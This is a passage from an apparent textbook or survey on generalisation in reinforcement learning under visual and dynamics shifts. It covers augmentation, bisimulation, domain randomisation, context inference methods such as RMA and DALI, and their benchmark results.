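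## New observations: the same situation seen differently

A change in observations as small as a repainted kitchen floor can make an agent fail, even though the best action in every state stays the same. This can happen because nothing in its training required the agent to distinguish the floor from the features relevant to its task.

### How a policy comes to depend on the scoreboard

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case of such overfitting in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained an agent on 47 levels, rewarding it for moving right, and tested it on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. None of these affects the obstacles ahead, but the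 timer and background are correlated with the agent's progress. The game is deterministic, so a given time on the clock tends to go with a given place in the level, and the background scrolls backwards as the character advances.

An agent that received only the scoreboard as its input reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40. Both scores are still far below 5,000, so the scoreboard explains only a small part of the shortfall. The misleading background remained, and the test levels also had new layouts.

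They call this failure *observational overfitting*, and a linear model shows how it arises. Suppose the best action is $a = Ps$ for some matrix $P$, and the agent observes two encodings of the state stacked together, $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$. The first encoding is the same in every level, while the second changes with the level $\theta$. Each matrix satisfies $W^\top W = I$, so either encoding is enough to recover the state. Now consider the policy

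$$a = \alpha P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s).$$

In training level $\theta$ this equals $Ps$ for every value of $\alpha$, so the training reward is the same for all of them. In a new level $\theta'$, the second term becomes $(1-\alpha)PW_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}s$, which is generally wrong, so only $\alpha = 1$ generalises to new levels.

For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start leaves the policy dependent on the second encoding. In simulations, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of that encoding's length. Adding linear layers to the policy shrank the gap, even though the extra layers do not let it represent any new functions. The gap therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the data.

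### Many images, few hidden states

The *block MDP* makes the idea of "the same situation" precise. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, define it by a small set of hidden states $S$, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ and a function $q(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The set of observations may be infinite. The crucial assumption is that no observation can come from two different states, so there is a perfect decoder $\psi$ with

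$$\psi(o) = s \quad \text{whenever } q(o \mid s) > 0.$$

The observations then fall into separate blocks, one for each hidden state. Pictures of the same moment in the kitchen belong to one block, whether the floor is green, blue or white.

With a good decoder, an agent can learn over the small set of hidden states instead of the huge set of images. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as reducing the problem to a tabular one, in which the agent can store a separate entry for each state. Du and colleagues showed how to learn the decoder without seeing the hidden states. Their algorithm predicts which earlier state and action led to each observation, and groups observations that have the same predicted past. The experience it needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states and does not depend explicitly on the number of possible images. The method requires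 different hidden states to have measurably different pasts.

The assumption of a perfect decoder excludes kitchens where a closed pot hides the number of onions. More importantly for generalisation, the guarantee covers only images drawn from the $q$ that the agent trained with. An observation shift replaces $q$ with another function, so the learned decoder may assign the new images to the wrong states. To prevent this, the agent needs a further assumption about which differences between images leave the state unchanged. A person supplies this assumption in data augmentation, bisimulation derives it from rewards and transitions, and pretrained encoders learn it from other image datasets.

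### Which visual changes do the most damage

If a policy reacts only to the current image, its behaviour in terms of hidden states is

$$\pi_q(a \mid s) = \sum_o q(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o).$$

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky et al., 2026) proves that running a policy $\pi$ under new visuals produces the same distribution of states and actions as running the corresponding policy $\pi_q$ in the unchanged task. Repainting the kitchen therefore has the same effect as leaving it alone and changing the cook's policy.

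The experiments measured how much the policy changes when the visuals change in a simple platform game, where the agent must run to the right and get past obstacles. PPO agents were trained on one set of visuals and tested on another, using 34 pairs that each differed in a single visual parameter. The table gives average success rates over the pairs in each group.

| What changed | Training visuals | Test visuals |
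|---|---|---|
| Image filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the platforms | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Added distracting figures | 81% | 56% |
| Appearance of the agent's character | 76% | 60% |

Cherepanov and colleagues used the best value each run reached at any point in training, so both columns somewhat overstate performance. Even so, in most rows the trained agents succeeded less often than a policy that always holds right and jump without looking at the screen, which succeeds 59% of the time. That blind policy earned a far lower return than the trained agents, though, because jumping loses points. Under the image filters, agents still covered 88% of their usual distance but rarely reached the end.

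Agents trained on varied backgrounds coped much better with new ones. Agents trained against a black background lost 92% of their success rate when the background turned purple. Those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on three new colours, and those trained on three photographs lost nothing on a fourth. Domain randomisation is therefore an obvious first remedy when the simulator can change the scene's appearance. Data augmentation produces similar variety by editing the images afterwards.

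### Data augmentation

Augmentation applies a random transformation $\tau$ to the agent's images during training. It may crop or shift the image, alter its colours, blank out a patch, or blend in an unrelated photograph (*random overlay*). *Random convolution* passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but mostly keeps shapes. Using any of these transformations assumes that it changes neither the best action nor that action's value. Mirroring the image breaks this assumption in a game with "left" and "right" actions, because it reverses which one is correct.

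Even a valid transformation can disrupt reinforcement learning. PPO weights each recorded action by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)$, which compares the current policy with the one that collected the data. Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio must be 1. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) points out that replacing each image $o$ with an altered image $\tau(o)$ changes the numerator to $\pi_\theta(a \mid \tau(o))$. The ratio can then take almost any value, and PPO no longer estimates the quantity it should maximise.

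Their method, data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), computes the PPO objective on the original images and uses the altered ones only in two penalties:

$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\left(G_\pi + G_V\right),$$

$$G_\pi = \text{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tau(o))\right], \qquad G_V = \left(V(o) - V(\tau(o))\right)^2.$$

The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the first penalty pushes the policy to act alike on both versions of an image. The second pushes the predicted values for the two versions closer together. The weight $\alpha_r$ sets the strength of both penalties.

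On Procgen, where new levels combine new layouts with new visuals, DrAC averaged 138% of PPO's test score when it used the best of eight transformations for each game. Raileanu and colleagues also fed altered images straight into PPO. This reached 131% with the best transformations, but scored well below plain PPO in three games when they used greyscale or random convolution. The choice of transformation mattered more than the penalties, since DrAC with a randomly chosen transformation averaged only 103%. No single transformation was best in every game, and games that looked alike often needed different ones. An automatic selector reached 140% by more often choosing transformations that had recently led to high training returns, while still trying the others.

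Methods that learn action values have a different weakness. They train the estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(o', a'),$$

where $o'$ is the next image and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify two problems. If $\tau$ also alters $o'$, the target jumps about with each random draw, and the errors feed into later targets. And if the network trains only on altered images, it may fail to learn accurate values even for the originals.

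Their remedy, SVEA, always computes $y$ from the unaltered next image and trains on both versions of the current one:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(o,a) - y\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q(\tau(o),a) - y\right)^2.$$

The policy itself trains only on unaltered images. It benefits from augmentation indirectly, because it shares the image-processing layers with the value network.

Hansen and colleagues tested SVEA on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. The agent learns to control simulated bodies, such as a walking figure or a cart that balances a pole, in one fixed scene, and then faces random colours or video backgrounds. An episode can return at most 1,000. These are average test returns over five tasks, after 500,000 frames of training:

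| Method | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Small image shifts only (DrQ) | 603 | 578 |
| SVEA with random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA with random overlay | 889 | 848 |

The two versions of SVEA handle new colours equally well, but random convolution helps much less with moving backgrounds, which are unlike anything it shows the agent. SVEA's lead over SODA, the best earlier method, was smaller than its lead over DrQ. SODA uses augmentation in a separate prediction task and averaged 826 and 810 with random overlay.

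In the platform game, by contrast, SVEA did not learn the task at all. Cherepanov and colleagues found that PPO with random cropping and resizing also failed to learn, as did DrQ and CURL. Covering patches of the image with random colours, however, improved PPO on seven of the eight hardest visual changes. The researchers attribute the failures to transformations that move the image, since the agent needs exact screen positions to judge cliffs and time its jumps. This is plausible for the cropped version of PPO, but SVEA, DrQ and CURL also use different learning algorithms, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

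### Perturbing features instead of pixels

Perturbations can also be applied to an image network's internal features. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) adds a layer after the last convolution, where the network holds a coarse grid of features such as "enemy here" or "platform here". During training, the layer goes through the grid positions in random order and, with probability $\alpha$, swaps all the features at each position with those at a neighbouring one. The layer does nothing during testing. The method assumes that if jumping is right in one scene, it is probably still right when the objects have moved slightly. This assumption fails when a slight move changes the right action, for example at the edge of a cliff. On Procgen, agents with this layer generalised better than agents with other leading regularisation techniques.

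Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how new visuals change the features a trained network produces. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features varied most. New backgrounds, distracting figures and character designs mainly shifted or stretched the features along those directions. In their platform game, the first ten directions accounted for nearly all of the change.

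The method therefore adds random noise along the leading directions during training, in proportion to how much the features naturally vary along each. It beat image augmentation on four of five Procgen games and also improved results on simulated robot tasks. It doesn't require a hand-chosen transformation, but it assumes that new visuals change the features along directions in which they already vary, and it offers no protection against changes in other directions. The leading directions may also carry information the task needs, in which case the policy must learn to act well despite noise in that information.

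### Bisimulation: judging images by their consequences

Du and colleagues' decoder groups observations by their past. *Bisimulation* groups states by their future. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$, they give the same reward and lead to each group $G$ of bisimilar states with the same probability:

$$R(s_i,a) = R(s_j,a), \qquad T(G \mid s_i,a) = T(G \mid s_j,a).$$

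Exact equality is too strict for continuous problems, where a tiny difference in reward would separate two states completely. Researchers therefore use a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \left[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a) - R(s_j,a)| + c\,W_1\!\left(T(\cdot \mid s_i,a),\,T(\cdot \mid s_j,a);\,d\right)\right].$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition of $d$ is recursive because $W_1$ depends on $d$. If two kitchens differ only in floor colour, their distance is zero. Suppose instead that two states give equal rewards now, but one action leads to successors that differ only in their rewards, by 20. With $c = 0.9$, the successors are $0.1 \times 20 = 2$ apart and the original states are $0.9 \times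 2 = 1.8$ apart.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a training method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). An encoder converts each image into a list of numbers $z$. For pairs of recorded steps, training reduces

$$\left(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\!\left(\hat T(\cdot \mid z_i,a_i),\,\hat T(\cdot \mid z_j,a_j)\right)\right)^2,$$

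where $\hat T$ is a learned model of the transitions and $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that is easy to compute for Gaussian distributions. The distance between two encodings thus comes to match the difference in their consequences. A network that learns by redrawing its input, on the other hand, has to store every cloud. DBC coped better than such methods when moving shapes or videos filled the background, and in a simulated driving task it learned to disregard clouds, weather and time of day.

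Ferns and colleagues showed in 2004 that the bisimulation distance between two states also limits how much their optimal values can differ, and *MICo* (2021) cites this result as the main reason for using the distance. Practical versions need further assumptions, such as Gaussian or deterministic transitions, and *MICo* proposes a similarity measure that doesn't need them. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the usual distance fails to distinguish some different situations and fixes the balance between present reward and future states in advance. Its revised distance adjusts that balance during training.

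Bisimulation relies on the rewards and transitions in the training data to show what is relevant. If the agent has not yet earned any reward, an encoder that maps every image to the same point satisfies the DBC objective perfectly. The objective also specifies how far apart the encodings should be but not which pixels the encoder should use, so an encoder that used Sonic's timer could satisfy it in the training levels. And if every training image has the same background, no pair of images can train the encoder to ignore backgrounds.

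### Encoders trained on other images

A pretrained encoder learns from a large collection of photographs or videos before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers often freeze it and train only the policy on its output. Examples are DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, and R3M, which was built for robot manipulation. This approach assumes that features that describe images in general include the ones the task needs, and that these features change little when the scene looks different.

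The second part of the assumption holds only roughly. When Zelezetsky and colleagues applied mild to moderate visual changes to the input of a frozen DINOv2, its output still shifted, in the same pattern as that of networks trained on the task. A policy trained on one appearance can therefore still receive unfamiliar features. Freezing the encoder also does not stop the policy from relying on a misleading cue such as the timer, if the encoder's output includes it. Conversely, an encoder that captures the general look of a kitchen may blur details the policy needs, such as whether a pot holds two onions or three.

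Pretrained vision models can also remove irrelevant parts of the image. One method, SAM-G, uses the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, to mask out everything except the objects that matter for the task. This handles new backgrounds directly, but the policy cannot recover anything masked out by mistake, such as a shadow that shows how high a gripper is above the table.

### Colour changes, camera changes and the best current results

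Early benchmarks concentrated on colours and backgrounds. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) added harder versions of the same simulated control tasks. By then, agents could learn the originals as efficiently from images as from exact positions. In the hardest version, colours, background and camera pose all change continually during an episode. When these changes were mild, SVEA scored 42% higher than DrQ, and its returns fell more slowly as the changes intensified. *RL-ViGen* (2023) covered more kinds of task and visual change, and concluded that no existing algorithm could handle all of them.

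*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results on tasks from that benchmark. Its agent plans with a world model, predicting several steps ahead from an encoding of the current image. Planning makes an observation shift more damaging, because an error in the encoding grows with each predicted step. TD-MPC2, the planning agent it builds on, had a normalised score of only about 0.05 on the hardest video backgrounds.

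VIGOR changes the training of this agent in three ways:

1. Half of each training batch receives only small image shifts. The other half also receives a strong transformation, normally random overlay.
2. Starting from either kind of image, the model's predictions several steps ahead must match the encodings of mildly shifted later images.
3. The encodings of the mildly and strongly altered versions of the same frame must also match.

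Park and colleagues trained all agents in clean scenes and tested them on seven kinds of distraction, including changes to backgrounds, lighting, object colours and camera position. The table shows average returns over ten training runs, on six control tasks and four robot manipulation tasks.

| Method | Main approach | Control tasks | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | World model with augmentation | 778 | 132 |
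| SRM | Augmentation that removes image frequencies | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | Augmentation | 726 | 83 |
| HRSSM | World model with bisimulation | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 | World model | 635 | 64 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR's lead is small on the control tasks. It is much larger on the robot tasks, but returns there are low for every method and vary widely. Matching the predictions contributed most in a test on two of the robot tasks, where removing this step cut VIGOR's return to 46% of its original value. HRSSM's results fit the expectation that bisimulation learns little about irrelevant visuals from clean scenes, though HRSSM also differs from the other world models in other ways.

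The comparison also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) introduced Dr. G, a world-model agent that beat all its rivals on hard video backgrounds. Over Park and colleagues' seven distractions, it averaged 624 on the control tasks, slightly below DreamerV3. VIGOR's robustness also varies with the test. Park and colleagues describe it as independent of the augmentation used, because versions with other transformations also scored well overall, but the version with random convolution dropped sharply on video backgrounds, much as SVEA had.

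Camera changes pose a different problem from colour changes. A new colour leaves every object in the same place in the image, so the agent can succeed by ignoring colour. When the camera moves around the scene, the positions, sizes and angles of objects in the image change, near objects shift by different amounts from distant ones, and some parts become hidden behind others. The agent needs these properties to act, so it can't ignore them and has to work out where things are from the new viewpoint.

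The benchmark moves the camera but keeps its basic orientation. Park and colleagues ran a separate test with cameras rotated by up to 27 degrees in the easy setting and 72 in the hard one. The view stayed fixed in some episodes and drifted in others. Every method's performance dropped sharply, and none controlled the simulated bodies reliably. None of the agents had trained with rotated views, and small image shifts do not reproduce the effect of rotation.

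In some of the rotated views, the cart and pole were entirely out of the picture. The block MDP's assumption fails there because the image no longer determines the state, and no encoder could recover the state from that image alone. The agent would have to remember where the pole was and predict how it has moved since.

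## New dynamics: the same action has a different effect

An agent can recognise its situation correctly and still fail because its actions no longer have the effects they had in training. The same motor force accelerates a heavier robot less. A robot's feet slide when there is less friction, and its raised arm drops faster under stronger gravity. A motor delay postpones the force of each command without changing its strength, so the robot has already moved by the time a correction takes effect.

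*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) separates lasting changes in dynamics from noise. A gust of wind varies from one time step to the next, whereas a worn motor or a heavier load affects every step of an episode in the same way, so an agent can detect the pattern and correct for it.

Small changes in physics can make an agent fail even on a task that researchers have long considered solved. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) introduced CARL in *Contextualize Me*, a library that adds adjustable contexts to standard tasks. Of its 145 adjustable features, 99% affect the dynamics. They trained an agent to balance a pendulum under the default physics, then scaled one feature at a time to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its default. The agent coped with a wider or narrower range of starting angles, but did poorly under many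 changes to gravity, the pendulum's length, its maximum speed or the simulator's time step. The task was hard at maximum speeds below 0.7 times the default and abruptly became easier above that.

### Four objectives

The four main strategies for handling dynamics shift differ in what the policy receives as input and in whether training optimises for the average or the worst case. As before, $c$ is the context, which here determines the physics, and $\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ is the policy's expected return under that physics.

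| Strategy | Objective | Input to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)]$ | State |
| Robust MDP | $\max_\pi \min_{c \in U} \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)$ | State |
| Context-aware policy | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}[\mathcal{R}(\pi(\cdot \mid s, c), \mathcal{M}_c)]$ | State and true context |
| Context inference | $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}[\mathcal{R}(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z), \mathcal{M}_c)]$ | State and an estimate $z$ from recent transitions |

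In a robust MDP, the transition function can be any member of a set, and the policy must do as well as possible under the worst member. $U$ is the set of contexts the designer wants to guard against.

Suppose a kitchen floor may be dry or slippery, and a cook can run or walk. These invented returns show what each strategy would choose:

| Policy | Dry floor | Slippery floor | Average, if equally likely | Worst case |
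|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 200 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| Always walk | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Knows the floor | 200 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Tests the floor first | 190 | 90 | 140 | 90 |

If the cook has to use one speed everywhere, domain randomisation favours running and the robust objective favours walking. If only one floor in ten is slippery, running averages 184 points and walking averages 100, but the robust objective still favours walking. That caution makes sense if a fall would destroy the robot, but otherwise it loses 84 points on average. Biedenkapp makes the same general point, that training for the worst case produces highly conservative policies. The minimax regret objective from level design would favour running here, because running scores at most 60 points below the better speed for the floor, while walking can score 100 below.

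A cook who knows the floor does at least as well as either fixed policy in both cases. A cook who tests the floor first loses a few points but still gets most of this advantage.

### Domain randomisation on a real robot

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target, then ran the policy on a real arm with no further training. They randomised 95 parameters in the simulation. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from 0.25 to 4 times its default and joint damping from 0.2 to 20 times its default, while puck friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. To imitate motor delay, they added a random extra wait to the usual 40 milliseconds between actions. The average extra wait varied by episode, from 1 to 8 milliseconds.

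| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, with the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, current state only | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helps, even judging from so few trials. The benefit of memory is less certain but plausible, because a network with memory can work out how heavy or slippery the puck is from its motion. Domain randomisation therefore overlaps with context inference whenever the policy has a memory.

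The memory policy's success on the real arm fell to 29% when training left out the small delays by fixing the time between actions, to 25% when it left out sensor noise, and to 64% when it fixed the masses of the arm's parts. A designer who leaves out an important parameter may therefore gain little from randomising the others.

Training one policy for many contexts can also reduce performance. In a task where a cart balances a pole, Benjamins and colleagues trained one agent on 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, without telling it the length, and a separate agent for each length. The general agent scored at least 30 points lower on average than these specialists and completed around 40% fewer episodes. They call regret averaged over contexts the *optimality gap*. Comparing the general agent with specialists only approximates this gap, because a specialist may not achieve the best possible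 return.

### Changing the reward when varied training is impossible

Domain randomisation requires an environment whose physics the designer can vary during training. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a developer who can train in only one environment and receives nothing but a score from others. Their method, GERS, adds a term to the training reward:

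$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the normalised state and action values and $\nu$ is a list of weights. An evolutionary search looks for weights that make the trained policy generalise:

1. Propose 60 sets of weights.
2. For each set, train a copy of the current policy with PPO for 81,920 steps under the default physics, using the altered reward.
3. Score each new policy by the original reward in 25 validation environments with different physics.
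4. Use the scores to update the search, continue from the best policy, and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

The GERS experiments used four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each task scaled two physical parameters, such as mass, friction or gravity, to between 0.1 and 3 times their defaults. Domain randomisation trained directly on the default environment and the 25 validation environments. The table shows average returns over five runs in 100 new environments with parameters from the same range.

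| Task | PPO, default physics only | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

These tests lie within the range of the validation environments. In a separate test with multipliers up to 4.5, GERS still did well on most tasks when one parameter exceeded 3, but its returns dropped sharply when both did.

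It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the altered reward. GERS trains thousands of policies and repeatedly keeps the one with the best validation score, which could improve generalisation even with the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The search also uses up to about 490 million training steps per task, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation.

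### Why appending the context can fail

A policy may need to know the context to choose the right action, as the earlier example with two contexts and two actions showed. The simplest way to provide the context is to append it to the state, so that the network receives both as a single list of numbers.

In experiments by Benjamins and colleagues, a simulated walker learned faster and reached higher returns when its input included the viscosity of its surroundings. But giving a pendulum agent the pendulum's length as input made no meaningful difference to its average performance.

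Part of the difficulty is mathematical. The first layer of a network with an appended context computes

$$W_s s + W_c c + b,$$

so the context adds the same amount whatever the state. Consider a cart that must return to position 0, with a motor that may be wired normally ($c = 1$) or in reverse ($c = -1$). The correct push is $a = -kcs$ for some positive $k$, where $s$ is the cart's position. A linear policy $a = ws + vc$ has the same slope $w$ in both contexts, but the task needs a slope of $-k$ in one and $+k$ in the other. A deeper network can approximate the product of $c$ and $s$ through its later layers, but it has to learn this from data, and the approximation may fail outside the training range.

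A *hypernetwork* is a network that produces the weights of another network. Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, use one in their Decision Adapter. An adapter $A$ is a small network inserted between two layers of the policy, and a hypernetwork $H$ sets its weights from the context:

$$x' = x + A\big(x;\, H(c)\big),$$

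where $x$ is the output of the previous layer. Because the adapter multiplies $x$ by weights that depend on $c$, the context can change how the policy responds to the state, including reversing the response.

Beukman and colleagues tested this on a problem much like the cart. The agent had to hold a point near zero, and the context multiplied the effect of its push, so a negative context reversed the push. They trained on contexts of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested on 201 values from −10 to 10. Most context-aware methods did well on the training contexts, and the Decision Adapter did best outside the range −5 to 5. A policy that wasn't given the context failed to generalise.

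Irrelevant context variables can also hurt generalisation. In the pole-balancing task, Beukman and colleagues added inputs that were always 1 in training and 0 in testing and had no effect on the physics. Without them, appending the context worked about as well as the adapter, but the adapter with 100 irrelevant inputs clearly outperformed appending with only 20. An input that never changes in training acts as a constant offset, so a network can come to depend on it without losing any reward.

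The adapter takes longer to train, and with a noisy context it does only about as well as appending that context. It also needs someone to measure the context, which is often impossible outside a simulator.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation: learning to estimate the context

*System identification* means estimating a system's properties from how it responds to commands. If a robot's leg moves 7 degrees when a command should move it 10, the load may be heavy or the motor weak. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this idea to make a four-legged robot adapt its walk within a second. The method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, is trained in two phases, both in simulation.

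1. **Train with privileged information.** The simulator supplies 17 numbers $e_t$ that describe the load, motor strengths, friction and local terrain height. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the robot's state $x_t$ and previous action, and PPO trains the encoder and policy together.
2. **Train an estimator.** A second network $\phi$ receives the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of movement, and learns to predict $z_t$ by reducing $\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$. The robot walks using the estimates $\hat z_t$ during this phase, so the estimator also learns from the stumbles that its own errors cause.

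On the real robot, both networks' weights stay fixed while the estimator updates $\hat z_t$ 10 times a second and the policy chooses actions 100 times a second.

The estimator predicts $z_t$ instead of the physical parameters because different parameters can have the same effect. If a heavier load and weaker motors produce the same movements, the estimator can't use the history to distinguish them, but it doesn't need to if both require the same response.

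Kumar and colleagues compared the methods in simulation. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and from 0.04 to 6 in testing. The load ranged from 0 to 6 kg in training and went up to 7 kg in testing. The other ranges were also slightly wider in testing, so the results mix interpolation with mild extrapolation. The physics changed about once every 100 steps during testing, whereas a context in the strict sense stays constant within an episode.

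| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its estimator | 52.1% |

The estimator gave most of the benefit of knowing the true context. Estimating the physical parameters did worse than domain randomisation, which supports the idea of predicting only what affects the robot's behaviour.

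Tests on the real robot required more extrapolation. The robot carried up to 12 kg, about its own weight and twice the maximum training load, with a high success rate. Without the estimator, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg but did not move forward. With the estimator, it crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training included no stairs. There were few trials, with only five for each indoor test.

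### DALI: a world model that infers the context

Rapid Motor Adaptation needs the simulator's true parameters during training. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) introduces DALI, which instead learns about the context by predicting what happens next. DALI builds on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences the model generates.

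DreamerV3 has a memory and could infer gravity from experience, but the same limited memory also has to track the motion of every object. DALI adds a separate context encoder $g$, which converts the last $K$ steps of observations and actions into a short list of numbers:

$$z_t = g(o_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1}).$$

A prediction network $f$ uses this list to predict the next observation, and both networks train to reduce the error

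$$\left\lVert o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, z_t) \right\rVert^2.$$

The same observation and action lead to different results under different gravity, so the prediction can be accurate only if $z_t$ contains information about gravity. In the best-performing version, the world model receives $z_t$ with each observation and carries the information forward in its memory. The policy then learns from imagined sequences that reflect the inferred physics.

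One test task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup. In training, gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 (Earth's is 9.81) and string length from 0.15 to 0.45. The extrapolation tests used values outside these ranges, with gravity as low as 0.98 or as high as 19.6 and strings as short as 0.03 or as long as 0.6. The table gives scores for agents that observed positions and speeds directly. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, and a score of 1 is close to perfect.

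| Test physics | DreamerV3 with domain randomisation | Best world model with the true context | DALI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training ranges | 0.92–0.95 | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| One parameter outside | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| All varied parameters outside | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Every method nearly solved interpolation, so those results do not show a need for context inference. DALI helped most in extrapolation, but it still lost more than half of its score there. When agents learned from images, DALI's extrapolation score was almost twice that of domain randomisation, but both were low (0.27 and 0.14). Part of the drop in extrapolation may reflect harder physics, since even an optimal agent may score less under extreme gravity.

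Röder and colleagues suggest that inferring the context beat knowing it because agents given the true context overfit to its training values. A gravity reading of 19.6, for example, is an unfamiliar input, and a network may respond to it badly. In a walking task with images, however, the best agent with the true context scored slightly higher in extrapolation than DALI (0.78 against 0.76).

Röder and colleagues also changed one of the numbers in $z_t$ and let the world model imagine the ball swinging freely. The ball swung faster and on a shorter string, so this number represented gravity and string length together. This fits the physics, because the period of a small swing, $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, depends only on the ratio of string length $L$ to gravity $g$, so the two can't be separated from the swing's timing alone.

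### When the controls reverse

When gravity or mass changes, an agent usually needs a somewhat stronger or weaker version of the same action. Reversed or swapped controls can require the opposite action, and a compromise between the two actions may fail in both contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks to compare these cases.

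DMA\*-SH combines context inference with adapters. An encoder infers the context from recent transitions, and a hypernetwork turns it into adapter weights. The prediction model, the policy and the value network all use the same adapter weights. Only prediction errors train the encoder and hypernetwork, so the adapters have to reflect how actions affect the environment.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine training contexts, interpolation and extrapolation.

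| Method | One policy can suit all contexts | Contexts need conflicting actions |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| True context, appended | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| True context, Decision Adapter | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Inferred context, appended | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation did almost as well as the other methods when one policy could suit every context, but far worse when the contexts conflicted. Adapters improved on appending the context by a smaller margin. On held-out contexts, DMA\*-SH scored 58.1% higher than domain randomisation and 11.5% higher than appending the true context.

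DMA\*-SH achieved higher returns than simpler versions, even though its context estimates contained less information about the true context. In a task where the mass varied and the motor could be reversed, its estimates clearly distinguished the two motor directions. They distinguished different masses less clearly, but mass had little effect on the best action.

### Does the test require inference?

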